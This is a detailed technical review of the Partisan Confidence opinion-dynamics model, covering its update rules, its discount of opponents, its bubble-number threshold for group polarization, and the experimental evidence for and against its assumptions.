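The two rules differ most when the speaker is a mild ally. If a listener at +0.6 gives a weight of 0.3 to an ally at +0.2, averaging moves the listener down to +0.48, while the lite version moves the listener up to +0.624.

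The two rules give different results because they treat the speaker's doubt differently. Averaging toward +0.2 is the same as combining a pull toward +1, with a fifth of the weight, and a pull toward 0, with the other four fifths. For the listener at +0.6, these pulls come to +0.024 and −0.144. The lite version keeps the first pull and drops the second. An averaging listener therefore treats "I'm only slightly in favour" mostly as a case for neutrality, while a listener in the lite version treats it only as a weak vote in favour. When the speaker is completely certain, the pull toward 0 has no weight, so the two rules give the same answer.

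This also explains why the lite version can make opinions extreme without biased assimilation. In the rule of Dandekar and colleagues, an ally at +0.2 adds 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other, and the listener's bias has to suppress the 0.4. In the lite version, the ally adds only the difference, 0.2, so there is no opposing contribution for bias to suppress.

The lite version still takes a kind of average, but of the listener's own opinion and the ends of the scale. The argument that nobody can pass the highest starting opinion no longer works, because +1 is always one of the numbers people average, even if nobody holds that opinion.

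### A completely isolated group

Rahmanian and colleagues first apply the lite version to a group that hears no outsiders. If the group is connected and all its members lean to the same side at some point, however slightly, everyone's opinion approaches the extreme on that side.

A group is "connected" here if, for each member, the influence weights of the other members add up to infinity over all future steps. Friends who keep talking at any regular interval meet this condition. Friends who halve the weight they give each other at every step don't, because the total stays finite, and their opinions can stop short of the extreme. A connected group can even consist of several circles that never talk to each other.

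The proof is simple in this case. In a group whose members are all in favour, one step multiplies a listener's distance from +1 by

1 − Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ

When Ana at +0.3 hears only Ben, her distance from +1 shrinks by 15 percent, from 0.7 to 0.595, moving her to +0.405. No member's opinion can fall, so the least confident member's starting opinion sets a minimum rate at which everyone's distance shrinks.

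If the six mildly agreeing people, whose opinions lie between +0.2 and +0.4, each give the other five a total weight of 0.6, each one's distance from +1 shrinks by at least 12 percent per step. All six therefore pass +0.99 within 35 steps.

A weaker start mostly just delays the move to the extreme. If every member of such a group starts at +0.1, they pass +0.99 after 11 steps, compared with 16 if they all start at +0.01. Their opinions follow an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first because nobody is confident enough to influence anyone much, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the end of the scale.

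Nobody in this group discounts or dislikes anyone, and nobody has to start out extreme. Rahmanian and colleagues stress both points because many earlier models needed either hostility or a few initial extremists. Their claim that the underlying idea is unusual is less convincing, because in a family of models going back to at least 2008, people on the same side already strengthen each other's convictions. Banisch and Shamon (2022) describe these models in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* and call the mechanism opinion reinforcement.

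The result doesn't apply to a group with even one member on the other side, though in practice a very weak dissenter soon switches sides. For example, someone at −0.01 who hears five friends at +0.3, whose weights total 0.6, moves to +0.17 in one step.

### The discount

Outsiders are a serious problem for the lite version because the farther someone is from an extreme, the harder they can be pulled toward it. Ana at +0.3 is 0.7 away from +1 and 1.3 away from −1, so an opponent pulls her nearly twice as hard as an equally confident ally with the same influence weight. The opponent pulls four times as hard when Ana is at +0.6, and nineteen times as hard when she is at +0.9. The more convinced people are, the more easily a single opponent can sway them, which seems backwards.

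The full version multiplies each pull by a discount:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ + Σ dᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ) wᵢⱼ |xⱼ| (sgn(xⱼ) − xᵢ)

If the speaker and listener are on the same side, the discount dᵢ is 1 and nothing changes. If they are on opposite sides, it is at most

1 − (1 − d)|xᵢ|ᵝ

where d is between 0 and 1 and β is positive. This is the fraction of an opponent's normal weight that the listener keeps. Rahmanian and colleagues added it to represent confirmation bias, and to bring the model closer to Baron's version of groupthink.

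The table gives the fraction for d = 0.4.

| Listener's confidence | β close to 0 | β = 0.4 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A neutral listener doesn't discount anyone, since someone without a side has no opponents. The formula makes the discount grow gradually as the listener moves away from neutral. Otherwise, a person whose opinion drifted from 0 to +0.01 would suddenly give opponents less than half their former weight, as in the column for β close to 0.

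Rahmanian and colleagues assume that more convinced people are more biased, so the discount grows with confidence. The discount factor d is the fraction of an outsider's weight that a completely certain listener keeps. A high exponent β limits heavy discounting to listeners who are nearly certain, while a low β extends it to nearly everyone who has picked a side. With d and β both at 0.4, the values Rahmanian and colleagues use in a simulation, Ana would keep 63 percent of the outsider's weight and move to +0.372.

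Together, d and β represent how sensitive an issue is. The same townspeople might ignore opponents on abortion (low d, low β) but listen to everyone about a bus route (d close to 1). This interpretation is reasonable, but Rahmanian and colleagues don't estimate either number from data, so for now "sensitivity" is only a label for the two settings.

They treat the formula as an upper bound because they consider any exact formula too restrictive for a real social network. Ana may ignore an opponent completely on Monday and give him half his weight on Friday, and Ben may follow another pattern, as long as neither exceeds the bound. An upper bound is enough because an opponent can only pull a person in favour downward, so a stronger discount leaves that person's opinion at least as high as a weaker one would. The advantage carries over to later steps because, in this model, a rise in one person's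 opinion never lowers anyone else's next opinion.

That argument works once all members share a side. Before that, a strong discount can delay agreement. Suppose a group member at −0.2 hears friends at +0.5 with a total weight of 0.6. In the lite version, the member moves to +0.16 in one step, but with a uniform discount factor of 0.4 they only reach −0.06. People in this model discount anyone on the opposite side, including friends, but not strangers who agree with them. The discount is limited to outsiders only when no opponents remain inside the bubble.

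Discounting outsiders can reverse the outcome. Suppose all members of a group are at +0.3 and influence each other with a total weight of 0.6, while outsiders who never move from −1 have a total weight of 0.1. In the lite version, which has no discount, the members pull each other up by 0.126 and the outsiders pull them down by 0.130. The group slips to +0.296, keeps falling, crosses neutral and ends at −1. With a uniform discount factor of 0.4, the outsiders pull the members down by only 0.052, so the group rises to +0.374 and continues to about +0.86. The ratio of inside to outside influence is 6 in both cases. Rahmanian and colleagues call this ratio the bubble number when it holds for every member at every step.

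### Do milder allies strengthen a view?

The model's most important assumption is that a milder ally makes people more convinced, because the isolation result depends on it. Yue, Miyoshi and Yue (2021), in *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity*, tested a very similar assumption. They showed 38 people 45 short clips of human movements and then asked, for each of 90 clips, whether it had appeared before. Participants answered on a slider from −100 (certainly not) to +100 (certainly), so the sign showed their side and the size showed their confidence, as in the model. They then saw three computer-generated answers, presented one at a time as those of teammates, and could revise their own after each.

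Participants who saw a slightly less confident ally tended to become more confident, which averaging can't explain. When the ally was much less confident, their confidence rose less and sometimes fell. The lite version predicts the smaller increase but not the decrease. People may take an ally's view as support unless the ally has strong doubts, which they may take as a warning.

Yue and colleagues conclude that people respond most to allies whose confidence is similar to their own. Part of this pattern may come from how they measured it, because they divided each participant's movement by the gap between the participant and the teammate. The lite version produces the same pattern without any similarity bias. If a listener at +0.4 gives a speaker a weight of 0.3, an ally at +0.5 moves the listener by 0.09, or 90 percent of the gap. An ally at +0.9 moves the listener further, by 0.162, but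 that is only 32 percent of the gap. They also found that, over three rounds, teammates whose confidence rose gently increased participants' confidence more effectively than teammates whose confidence rose steeply, which is harder to reconcile with the model.

Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, found a similar effect in 16 pairs of men. Each man looked for a slightly different pattern among six striped patches, decided which of two displays contained it, and bet up to £1 on his answer in five steps. The pair then discussed the answer and placed a joint bet. Of the rules the researchers compared, the one that best described the joint bets added the two men's bets, up to the maximum, when they agreed and subtracted one from the other when they disagreed. Two men who agreed and had bet three and two steps would tend to bet all five,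 whereas averaging would give two and a half. The rule didn't fit perfectly, however, and a joint bet may not show what either man privately believed afterwards.

Becoming more confident after agreeing was sensible in this experiment, because even a hesitant partner's agreement was additional evidence. When both men saw the same target, each was right about 70 percent of the time on his own. Both were therefore right in about 49 percent of trials and both wrong in about 9 percent, so when they agreed they were right 84 percent of the time.

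The most serious objection to the isolation result is that the model applies this kind of boost again at every step, even if the two people have learned nothing in between. One conversation with a mild ally may well make me more confident, but the fiftieth probably won't. In the model, two isolated friends who each start at +0.1 become certain by repeating themselves to each other. Persuasive arguments theory has a stopping point, because a group eventually runs out of arguments its members haven't heard. The Partisan Confidence model has none, so, like the rule of Dandekar and colleagues, it carries a group well past the typical shift from 6 to 7 on a scale from zero to eight. With a total weight of 0.6 and no outsiders, the group passes 7.9 at the fifth step.

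In other experiments, people mostly compromise. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, asked 203 Americans to estimate how many animals were in a picture, and another 213 to predict each party's share of the vote in individual states in the 2020 presidential election. Participants then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. They moved part of the way toward it in 72 percent of cases in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second. In most of the remaining cases they kept their original estimate, and they rarely copied the other person's.

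These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Yue and colleagues, because the opinions are of different kinds. A count of animals is a quantity, and someone who guesses 60 has no reason to guess higher after hearing 50. An answer to "did you see this clip?" expresses how confident someone is in a side. Political opinions can be of either kind. Someone who wants a large tax increase may compromise with someone who wants a small one, but two people who are both fairly sure that taxes should rise may reassure each other. The Partisan Confidence model suits the second case much better than the first.

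Direct evidence on political or moral opinions is scarce. Banisch and Shamon cite a 2022 experiment that tried to measure opinion reinforcement through social approval, but its results were inconclusive.

### Do confident speakers always weigh more?

Confidence makes speakers more influential. In a study of pairs of men by Pescetelli and colleagues, the man who had bet more on a given trial had more influence on the pair's joint bet. Men who were better at judging when they were right had no such advantage.

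*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* reports another experiment with pairs, in which one member had stronger evidence than the other. That member was more confident and persuaded the other in about 86 percent of trials. Since the confident member also had the better evidence, the result doesn't show that confidence alone is persuasive.

The model requires influence to be proportional to confidence, not just to increase with it, so a speaker with confidence 0.8 has four times the influence of a speaker with confidence 0.2 and the same influence weight. Gradassi and colleagues found a much flatter relationship, in which hesitant people had more relative influence than the model gives them. In the animal task, unsure participants moved halfway toward a peer who reported high confidence (7 or more out of 10) and still moved about 38 percent of the way toward one who reported low confidence (3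 or less). If influence had been proportional to reported confidence, it would have at least doubled from the low reports to the high ones.

The listener's own confidence mattered too. When participants were already confident, the effect of a confident peer fell from 12 percentage points to 5 in the animal task and from 8 to 5 in the election task. A confident speaker may therefore sway an undecided group much more than a convinced one.

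### Do neutral people exert no pull?

In the Partisan Confidence model, a speaker with an opinion of 0 has no effect on anyone. This makes sense for someone who has never thought about the issue, but not for an expert who has concluded after a year of study that the evidence is evenly balanced. Starnini and colleagues point out that neutrality and abstention aren't always the same, and this model treats both as abstention.

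The Partisan Confidence model can produce odd results. Suppose someone at +0.6 has ten friends, each with an influence weight of 0.1. Nine are firmly neutral, meaning they think there is no case for either side, and the tenth is at +0.2. Averaging moves the listener down to +0.02, which is too large a shift, but the Partisan Confidence model moves the listener slightly up, to +0.608.

*Source unreliability decreases but does not cancel the impact of social information* compared partners who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Participants were about 6 points more confident after agreement than after an uncertain response, and about 8 points more confident than after disagreement. The difference between uncertainty and disagreement was only 1.5 points and not statistically significant. Uncertainty and disagreement may both have had little effect, which would fit a model in which neutral people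 have no influence and listeners discount opponents heavily. Alternatively, an uncertain partner may lower confidence about as much as an opponent does, which would contradict the model.

### Do people discount opponents, and more so when confident?

Yue and colleagues found that opposing teammates lowered participants' confidence less than allied teammates raised it. The lite version predicts the reverse when teammates are equally confident and have equal weights, so this result supports the full version. It also suggests a stronger discount than the one Rahmanian and colleagues simulated. An opponent pulls a listener at +0.6 less than an equally confident ally does only if the listener keeps less than a quarter of the opponent's weight, and with d and β at 0.4 the listener still keeps half. However, the comparison is rough because the computer drew teammates' answers from a limited range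 that depended on the participant's own answer, so there were few strong opponents.

The discount can also be small. In Gradassi and colleagues' election task, participants moved 30 percent toward a peer on average, and 3 percentage points further when the peer predicted the same winner as they did. Whether the prediction favoured the participant's own political side made no clear difference.

The evidence that the discount grows with confidence is mixed. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, 45 percent of participants' answers switched sides when the first teammate disagreed. The answers that switched had started at an average confidence of 15 out of 100, compared with 36 for those that didn't. But an answer at 15 needs only a small change to switch sides, so this gap would appear even if everyone discounted opponents equally.

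*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw more dots and could change their minds. The researchers changed the display to raise confidence without improving accuracy, and the people whose confidence rose most became least likely to change their minds. Brain recordings showed that after a confident choice, the brain responded more strongly to confirming dots and largely stopped responding to disconfirming ones. Similarly, in *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, people who had become confident in a new belief about themselves learned only a little from feedback that contradicted it.

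Other results point the opposite way. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalysed nine datasets with 176 people who judged the average colour of eight shapes. When they rated their confidence, people gave too much weight to the shapes that conflicted with their choice. *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags* cites a meta-analysis in which high confidence tended to reduce confirmation bias. The proposed explanation is that secure people don't find contrary views threatening.

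If secure people do listen more, the fraction in the table should rise with confidence instead of falling, at least on some issues. Rahmanian and colleagues' proof doesn't work with a rising bound, but they could still use a constant bound equal to the highest fraction any member keeps. The guarantee would be weaker, because the most open-minded member would determine the discount for the whole group.

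## How isolated and how convinced must a bubble be?

Suppose the members of a group influence one another six times as much as outsiders influence them, nobody discounts anyone, and the outsiders never move from −1. As in the earlier example, a group that starts at +0.3 ends at −1. If it starts at +0.35, it climbs to +0.5 and stays there. Rahmanian and colleagues prove where the boundary between these outcomes lies for bubbles in general, which depends on the group's isolation, the discount, and the confidence of the least convinced member.

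### The bubble number

The bubble number, γ, is the largest number for which, at every time step, each member's total influence from inside the group is at least γ times their total influence from outside. If Ana's ratio of inside to outside influence is 10 but Ben's is 5, the group's bubble number is at most 5. If any member hears only outsiders for one step, the bubble number is 0.

This makes γ a strict measure that is also hard to calculate from network data. It is easier to divide the total influence within a group by the total influence entering it from outside. Rahmanian and colleagues show that this overall ratio is never smaller than γ. A group with an overall ratio of 10 therefore has a bubble number of at most 10, and perhaps a much lower one if a few members spend most of their time among outsiders.

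A group's size doesn't determine its bubble number, γ. Four friends in a city of a million can have a bubble number of 10 if they mostly talk to each other, while a party with millions of supporters can have one below 1. γ also doesn't depend on how much people talk in total. Doubling every influence weight makes opinions move faster but leaves γ unchanged.

### The worst case

A guarantee has to hold in the worst possible surroundings. For a group that leans in favour, these are outsiders who are all at −1 and stay there. Suppose everyone in the group is at α, and everyone keeps the same fraction d of an opponent's normal weight. If we use the outsiders' total weight as the unit, the insiders' total weight on each member is at least γ. The two pulls on a member are then as follows:

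- The upward pull is at least γα(1 − α), because the insiders' confidence is α and the member is 1 − α away from +1.
- The downward pull is d(1 + α), because the outsiders are completely confident and the member is 1 + α away from −1.

The group is sure to rise if γα(1 − α) > d(1 + α), which is the same as

γ/d > (1 + α) / (α(1 − α))

Only the ratio γ/d matters here, so halving the fraction of an opponent's weight that members keep helps the group as much as doubling its isolation.

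The right-hand side is large at both ends of the scale. Members near 0 aren't confident enough to influence one another much. Members near +1 have hardly any room left to rise, while the outsiders have nearly the whole scale to pull them back across. The easiest point in between is α = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, where the right-hand side equals 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. If γ/d is below 5.83, the outsiders can win at every level of confidence. If it is above 5.83, the insiders win at every level between a starting threshold, α1, and a final level, α2. Writing r for γ/d, these are

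α1 = (r − 1 − √(r² − 6r + 1)) / 2r

α2 = (r − 1 + √(r² − 6r + 1)) / 2r

| γ/d | Starting threshold α1 | Final level α2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.83 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

For example, suppose insiders have a total weight of 0.6 and outsiders 0.075, a ratio of 8, with no discount. At +0.2, members pull one another up by 0.096 and outsiders pull them down by 0.090, so the group's opinion rises slightly. At +0.15, the upward pull is 0.077 and the downward pull is 0.086, so the opinion falls. The starting threshold of 0.18 lies between these two opinions.

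A little extra isolation makes a big difference when the ratio is just above 5.83. Between ratios of 6 and 8, the confidence a group needs falls by almost half, and the distance it is sure to move triples. Extra isolation has much less effect at high ratios, where α1 is close to d/γ and α2 is about 2d/γ below 1.

The final level is a lower bound, and opinions can end up well above it if the outsiders are less hostile than in the worst case. A group that starts above α2 may become more moderate. With a ratio of 8, members who start at +0.9 and face outsiders fixed at −1 moderate to +0.70. For a group that convinced, the result limits how far outsiders can moderate it but doesn't imply any group polarization.

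If everyone in a large population gives everyone else the same weight, a group's bubble number depends only on its size. A group that makes up a share s of the population has a bubble number of s/(1 − s). Without a discount, γ passes 5.83 only if the group makes up at least about 85 percent of the population. With d = 0.2, about 54 percent is enough.

If people keep less than about 17 percent of an opponent's weight, the guarantee can apply even when γ is below 1, meaning that outsiders influence members more than other members do, before the discount. Unlike people in an ordinary bubble, members of such a group hear plenty of opposition, but they disregard it, so their distrust has the same effect as isolation. A remote village with open-minded inhabitants and a group of committed partisans in a mixed city can therefore have the same ratio γ/d.

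### Why the least convinced member can't slip back

The calculation above assumes that all members hold the same opinion, which is never true of a real group. Rahmanian and colleagues remove this assumption in their proof by following the lowest opinion in the group, z, whoever holds it at the time. Suppose z lies between α1 and α2.

Suppose a second population has the same influence weights, but every member of the group is at exactly z and every outsider is at −1. Nobody's opinion is higher in this imaginary population than in the real one. In the Partisan Confidence model, lowering anyone's opinion never raises anyone's next opinion, including their own, so the members' next opinions in the real population are at least as high as in the imaginary one. The imaginary population is the worst case from before, in which no member falls below z. No member of the real group falls below z either,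 so the group's lowest opinion can't drop.

The lowest opinion also can't level off below α2. Suppose α2 is 0.7 but the lowest opinion only approaches 0.5. At that level, the insiders' pull on each member exceeds the outsiders' by at least a fixed proportion of the insiders' influence on that member. Because the members are connected, this influence grows without limit over time and eventually lifts each of them to a level slightly above 0.5. The comparison with an imaginary population shows that they can't fall back below this level. Once every member has reached it, the lowest opinion stays at or above it, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every other limit below α2.

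The argument places no restriction on who knows whom inside the group, and the weights can change at every step. The drift can take arbitrarily long, because connected members can go years between conversations.

All members have to be above α1 at the same moment, but only once, and the group can get there by itself. Suppose nine members are at +0.6 and one is at +0.1. Insiders have a total weight of 0.6 on each member, shared equally, and outsiders at −1 have a total weight of 0.075, again with no discount. The ratio of insider to outsider weight is 8, which gives a starting threshold α1 of 0.18, so the tenth member is below it. In one step, the other nine pull that member up to +0.34 and stay slightly above +0.6. From then on, the guarantee covers all ten.

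### When confident people discount more

In the full version of the model, where the discount grows with confidence, 1 − (1 − d)αᵝ takes the place of the constant d in the worst case:

γα(1 − α) > (1 − (1 − d)αᵝ)(1 + α)

This has no simple general solution, but a computer can solve it for any particular d and β. For d = 0.4 and β = 0.4, the bubble number must exceed about 3.27. If everyone kept 40 percent of an opponent's weight regardless of confidence, 2.33 would be enough. The difference matters most at the start, when members aren't yet confident enough to discount much. With a bubble number of 4, the starting threshold is 0.29, compared with 0.13 under the constant discount, while the final levels are close, at 0.71 and 0.77.

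If members still give opponents some weight when they are certain, their group can't reach +1 against outsiders fixed at −1, because at +1 the insiders no longer pull upward while the outsiders still pull downward. Setting d to 0 removes this obstacle. If β is also 1, a member keeps the fraction 1 − α of an opponent's weight, which cancels the 1 − α in the upward pull. The group then moves up whenever γα > 1 + α, so if γ exceeds 2, it approaches +1 from any start above 1/(γ − 1). A bubble number γ of 3 requires a starting confidence above 0.5, and a bubble number of 5 requires more than 0.25.

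With d = 0, opinions converge to the end of the scale only if γ exceeds 2β, a condition Rahmanian and colleagues omit when they remark that d = 0 leads to the "ultimate" group polarization. Close to +1, members keep about β(1 − α) of an opponent's weight, and the opponent pulls them across a distance of almost 2, so the downward pull is about 2β(1 − α). The insiders' upward pull, about γ(1 − α), must be larger than this for opinions to keep moving toward the extreme.

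With β = 1, this condition means that γ must exceed 2. A higher β requires more isolation. With d = 0, β = 4 and a bubble number of 7, a group that starts above 0.23 is guaranteed to reach only about 0.86. If the bubble number is 5, there is no guarantee. The omission doesn't affect the main theorem, which requires the inequality to hold at every level between α1 and α2.

### What the simulations add

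Rahmanian and colleagues also ran three simulations, each with 500 people on a random network. Any two people had a 6 percent chance of a tie, so each person had about 30. Each tie was active in 80 percent of steps. The table gives the settings, with bubbles listed in the same order throughout each row.

| Simulation | Bubble sizes | γ | α1 | α2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite version, three bubbles and 124 other people | 159, 127, 90 | 8, 6, 12 | 0.18, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.81 |
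| Lite version, two bubbles | 261, 239 | 9, 6 | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.74, 0.50 |
| Full version, d = β = 0.4, two bubbles | 226, 274 | 3.5, 4 | 0.37, 0.29 | 0.63, 0.71 |

In the first simulation, the smallest bubble had the highest bubble number and appeared to polarize most. The network itself didn't isolate its members, who had on average about 5 ties inside the bubble and 25 outside. To reach a bubble number of 12, the researchers had to reduce the outside weights until a typical outsider had only about a fiftieth of a fellow member's influence. A small group whose members have many outside contacts therefore needs extreme favouritism to reach a high bubble number.

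The average starting opinion in every bubble was between −0.08 and +0.09, with a wide spread. In the largest bubble of the first simulation, for example, about 45 percent of members would have started on the negative side. So no bubble met the theorem's starting condition at first, and each had to settle on a side before the guarantee could apply. In the simulations they all did, and their opinions then moved beyond the final levels in the table.

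This early stage is the most informative part of the simulations, because a proof doesn't need them to confirm it. But with only one run for each setting, they can't show how often a mixed bubble comes to agree, or how often it settles on the side that was slightly ahead at the start. They also don't show what happens below the threshold, because all the bubble numbers were high enough for the guarantee. None of the simulations used outsiders fixed at −1.

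The second simulation ended with two camps whose median opinions had moved apart, and Rahmanian and colleagues compare this with a Pew Research Center chart of the growing divide between American parties. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model. The researchers chose to start the bubbles with slightly opposed average opinions, and a time step doesn't correspond to any number of months or years. Many models of bi-polarization could also produce a similar picture.

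The theorem allows more complicated outcomes than a split in two. If a population contains several bubbles that are all isolated enough, each can drift to either side, depending on where its members start. Three bubbles can end up in eight combinations, and ten in 1,024.

### Milder surroundings

Real outsiders are rarely all certain, hostile and impossible to persuade, so many groups can become more extreme without meeting the theorem's conditions. The cases below follow from the equation of Rahmanian and colleagues' model, although the researchers don't work them out.

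If the outsiders are fixed at −0.5, they have half the influence of outsiders at −1, so the ratio γ/d only has to exceed 2.91.

A divided outside world is even less of an obstacle. Suppose half of the outside influence comes from people fixed at +1 and half from people fixed at −1, with no discount. Their pulls mostly cancel, leaving a weak pull toward neutral. If the bubble number γ exceeds 1, a group that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 − 1/γ then rises to 1 − 1/γ and settles there. With a bubble number of 6, it reaches +0.83 even if it starts at +0.01. The guarantee for the same bubble number was only +0.50, and it required a start above +0.33.

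Two opposed bubbles can also be each other's outsiders. Suppose they are identical, each with bubble number γ, and everyone keeps a constant fraction d of an opponent's weight. If one is at +x and the other at −x, each member feels an outward pull of γx(1 − x) from their own bubble and an inward pull of dx(1 + x) from the other. The pulls balance at

x = (γ − d) / (γ + d)

The bubbles can rest at +0.5 and −0.5 when γ/d = 3, and at +0.71 and −0.71 when γ/d = 6. Such a resting point exists whenever γ is greater than d, but it isn't always stable.

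Suppose the first bubble becomes slightly more convinced and the second slightly less. The first now faces weaker opposition and the second faces stronger opposition, which makes the imbalance grow. On the other hand, the first has less room left to rise, which makes it shrink. For a small imbalance, the net growth per step is proportional to

1 − 2x + d/γ

The split is stable if this is negative. Substituting the resting value of x gives (γ/d)² − 4(γ/d) − 1 > 0, so γ/d must exceed 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24. At that boundary, the bubbles' resting values are about ±0.62.

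When γ/d is below 4.24, one bubble converts the other. For example, suppose γ/d is 3 and each person gives a total weight of 0.6 to their own bubble and 0.2 to the other, with no discount. The bubbles start at +0.55 and −0.50, close to their resting point.

| Step | First bubble | Second bubble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.55 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| 10 | +0.64 | −0.34 |
| 14 | +0.78 | −0.12 |
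| 16 | above +0.8 | +0.17 |
| Eventually | +1 | +1 |

The split looks stable for the first few steps. By the sixteenth step, the second bubble's opinion has crossed neutral, and after that the two bubbles strengthen each other's opinion. If they had started as exact mirror images, they would have stayed that way, just as mirrored starting opinions hide the instability in the two-island theorem.

If γ/d is 5, a small imbalance shrinks and the bubbles return to ±0.67. Beyond a tipping point near +0.85 and −0.35, the more convinced bubble pulls the other to its side and the split ends. A ratio of 5 is therefore enough to preserve two opposed camps if they are similar in confidence, although the theorem gives no guarantee below 5.83. The lower requirement makes sense because a rival bubble at −0.67 pulls less strongly than outsiders at −1 and can itself be pulled back.

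The same boundary appears in a model that doesn't represent confidence. *Phase Transitions of Best-of-Two and Best-of-Three on Stochastic Block Models* (Shimizu and Shiraga, 2019) studies two equally large communities in which each person holds one of two opinions. At every step, each person looks at two random contacts and adopts their opinion if the two agree. If ties within a community are more than 2 + √5 times as dense as ties between communities, disagreement can last for a time that grows exponentially with population size, depending on the starting opinions. Below that ratio, a population that starts with a clear majority quickly becomes unanimous.

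The exact match between the numbers shouldn't be given much weight, because the boundary changes with the rule. When people adopt the majority view of three random contacts, Shimizu and Shiraga find a boundary of 7. Lambiotte and Ausloos, in *Coexistence of opposite opinions in a network with communities*, use another majority rule, in which a person and two neighbours all take the majority opinion among the three. Their boundary is about 6.5. Just before the split disappears in their model, about 85 percent of each community still holds its own side's opinion, so a survey at that point would reveal little about how close the split was to ending.

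Lambiotte and Ausloos also let people sometimes pick an opinion at random. If this happens in a fifth of updates, the boundary rises from 6.5 to about 8. The Partisan Confidence model has no such random changes. If adding them had a similar effect, real bubbles would need more isolation than 4.24d to stay opposed.

### When isolation falls

A bubble facing outsiders fixed at −1 becomes gradually less extreme as its isolation weakens, until γ/d reaches 5.83. As γ/d falls slowly from 12 to 8 to 6, the group's resting level falls from +0.81 to +0.70 to +0.50, and at 5.83 it is +0.41. Below 5.83, the group has no positive resting level and slides past neutral to −1.

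The slide can be slow at first. Suppose insiders have a total weight of 0.6, there is no discount, and the group has settled at +0.50 with a ratio of 6. Outsiders then gain a little influence, and the ratio drops to 5.5. The group is at +0.40 after 10 steps and +0.29 after 20, then crosses neutral only eight steps later. For a while the change looks like mild moderation, because the two pulls almost cancel near +0.41 and the group moves slowly there.

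Restoring the old isolation works only if it happens in time. With a ratio of 6, the starting threshold is 0.33. If the ratio returns to 6 within 16 steps, the group is still above this threshold and climbs back to +0.50. If it returns one step later, the group is just below the threshold and keeps falling, even though the network is the same as before. Raising the ratio to 8 allows a little more time, because it lowers the threshold to 0.18 and the group can still recover at step 24.

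Once the group's opinion has crossed neutral, more isolation can't bring it back. Members now agree with the outsiders, so cutting every outside tie would only leave them to strengthen one another's new opinion. To reverse the change, people on the original side would have to do what the outsiders did and gain enough influence over members to overcome the group's agreement. If those people are certain and nobody discounts them, their influence must exceed about 17 percent of the members' influence on one another.

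In the model, opening an extreme group to outsiders is a risky way to moderate it. A small opening makes the group somewhat less extreme, but a slightly larger one makes it extreme on the other side. Even if the outsiders who convert the group are fixed at −0.5, its members end at −1, because each new ally pulls them toward the end of the scale. That seems an implausible account of how people change sides, and it results from the same assumption that lets two mildly convinced friends talk each other into certainty.

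A change can be hard to reverse even without that assumption. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulated a legislature with two parties of 50 members and ten issues. Members moved toward colleagues who were similar to them and away from those who were too different. As the researchers raised the importance of party membership, the parties suddenly split. When they lowered it again, the parties came back together only once it was far below the level at which they had split. When members tolerated somewhat less disagreement, the parties stayed split even after party membership no longer mattered at all, because by then the members disagreed on the issues themselves.

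Macy and colleagues also introduced a common threat, modeled as a new issue on which everyone initially agreed. A sufficiently important threat nearly always reunited the parties, however divided they were. A less important one could become another source of disagreement, depending on how polarized the parties already were. Their model relies on distancing, which has little experimental support, so it is better evidence that such irreversible splits are possible than that they are common.

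*Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception* (Qian and Asllani, 2025) describes a similar lag in a model without distancing. In the model, a new opinion spreads like an infection among 90 people in three communities, and people can also lose interest in it. If hearing the opinion repeatedly has a strong enough extra effect, it takes hold suddenly once people lose interest slowly enough. It then persists even if people go back to losing interest at a rate that had previously kept it out, and vanishes just as suddenly when they lose interest faster still.

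## What other mechanisms make groups more extreme in models?

In other models, people become more extreme because they learn new arguments, win approval, see how many others share their view, or recoil from opponents. Most of these mechanisms work even if people give outsiders' opinions full weight. Isolation makes a like-minded group more extreme in most of the models, but keeps it moderate in those where people recoil from opponents.

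### Reinforcement and forgetting

In the Partisan Confidence model, people who stop talking keep their opinions forever. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, assume instead that opinions fade toward neutral unless other people keep reinforcing them. Time is continuous, and an opinion can be any number, so the scale has no ends. The rule is

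rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + K Σ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(c xⱼ)

The term −xᵢ makes person i's opinion fade. Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if person i hears person j at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of interaction. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to +1. It turns the speaker's opinion into a pull toward the speaker's side and caps the pull of very extreme speakers.

The number c represents how controversial the issue is. A speaker at +0.2 has about 10 percent of the maximum pull when c is 0.5 and 54 percent when c is 3, so even mild supporters have a strong influence when the issue is controversial. Like "sensitivity" in the Partisan Confidence model, "controversy" is a label for a setting that nobody has measured directly.

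A speaker's pull doesn't depend on the listener's opinion, so an ally and an equally convinced opponent cancel each other out. Convinced people can therefore hold their position without discounting anyone. This is harder in the lite version of the Partisan Confidence model, where opponents have a stronger pull than allies.

The network changes all the time. In each step, a person becomes active with some probability, contacts m others, and hears back from each with probability r. Most people are rarely active and a few are active constantly. The average activity, ⟨a⟩, is about 0.041 in the simulations.

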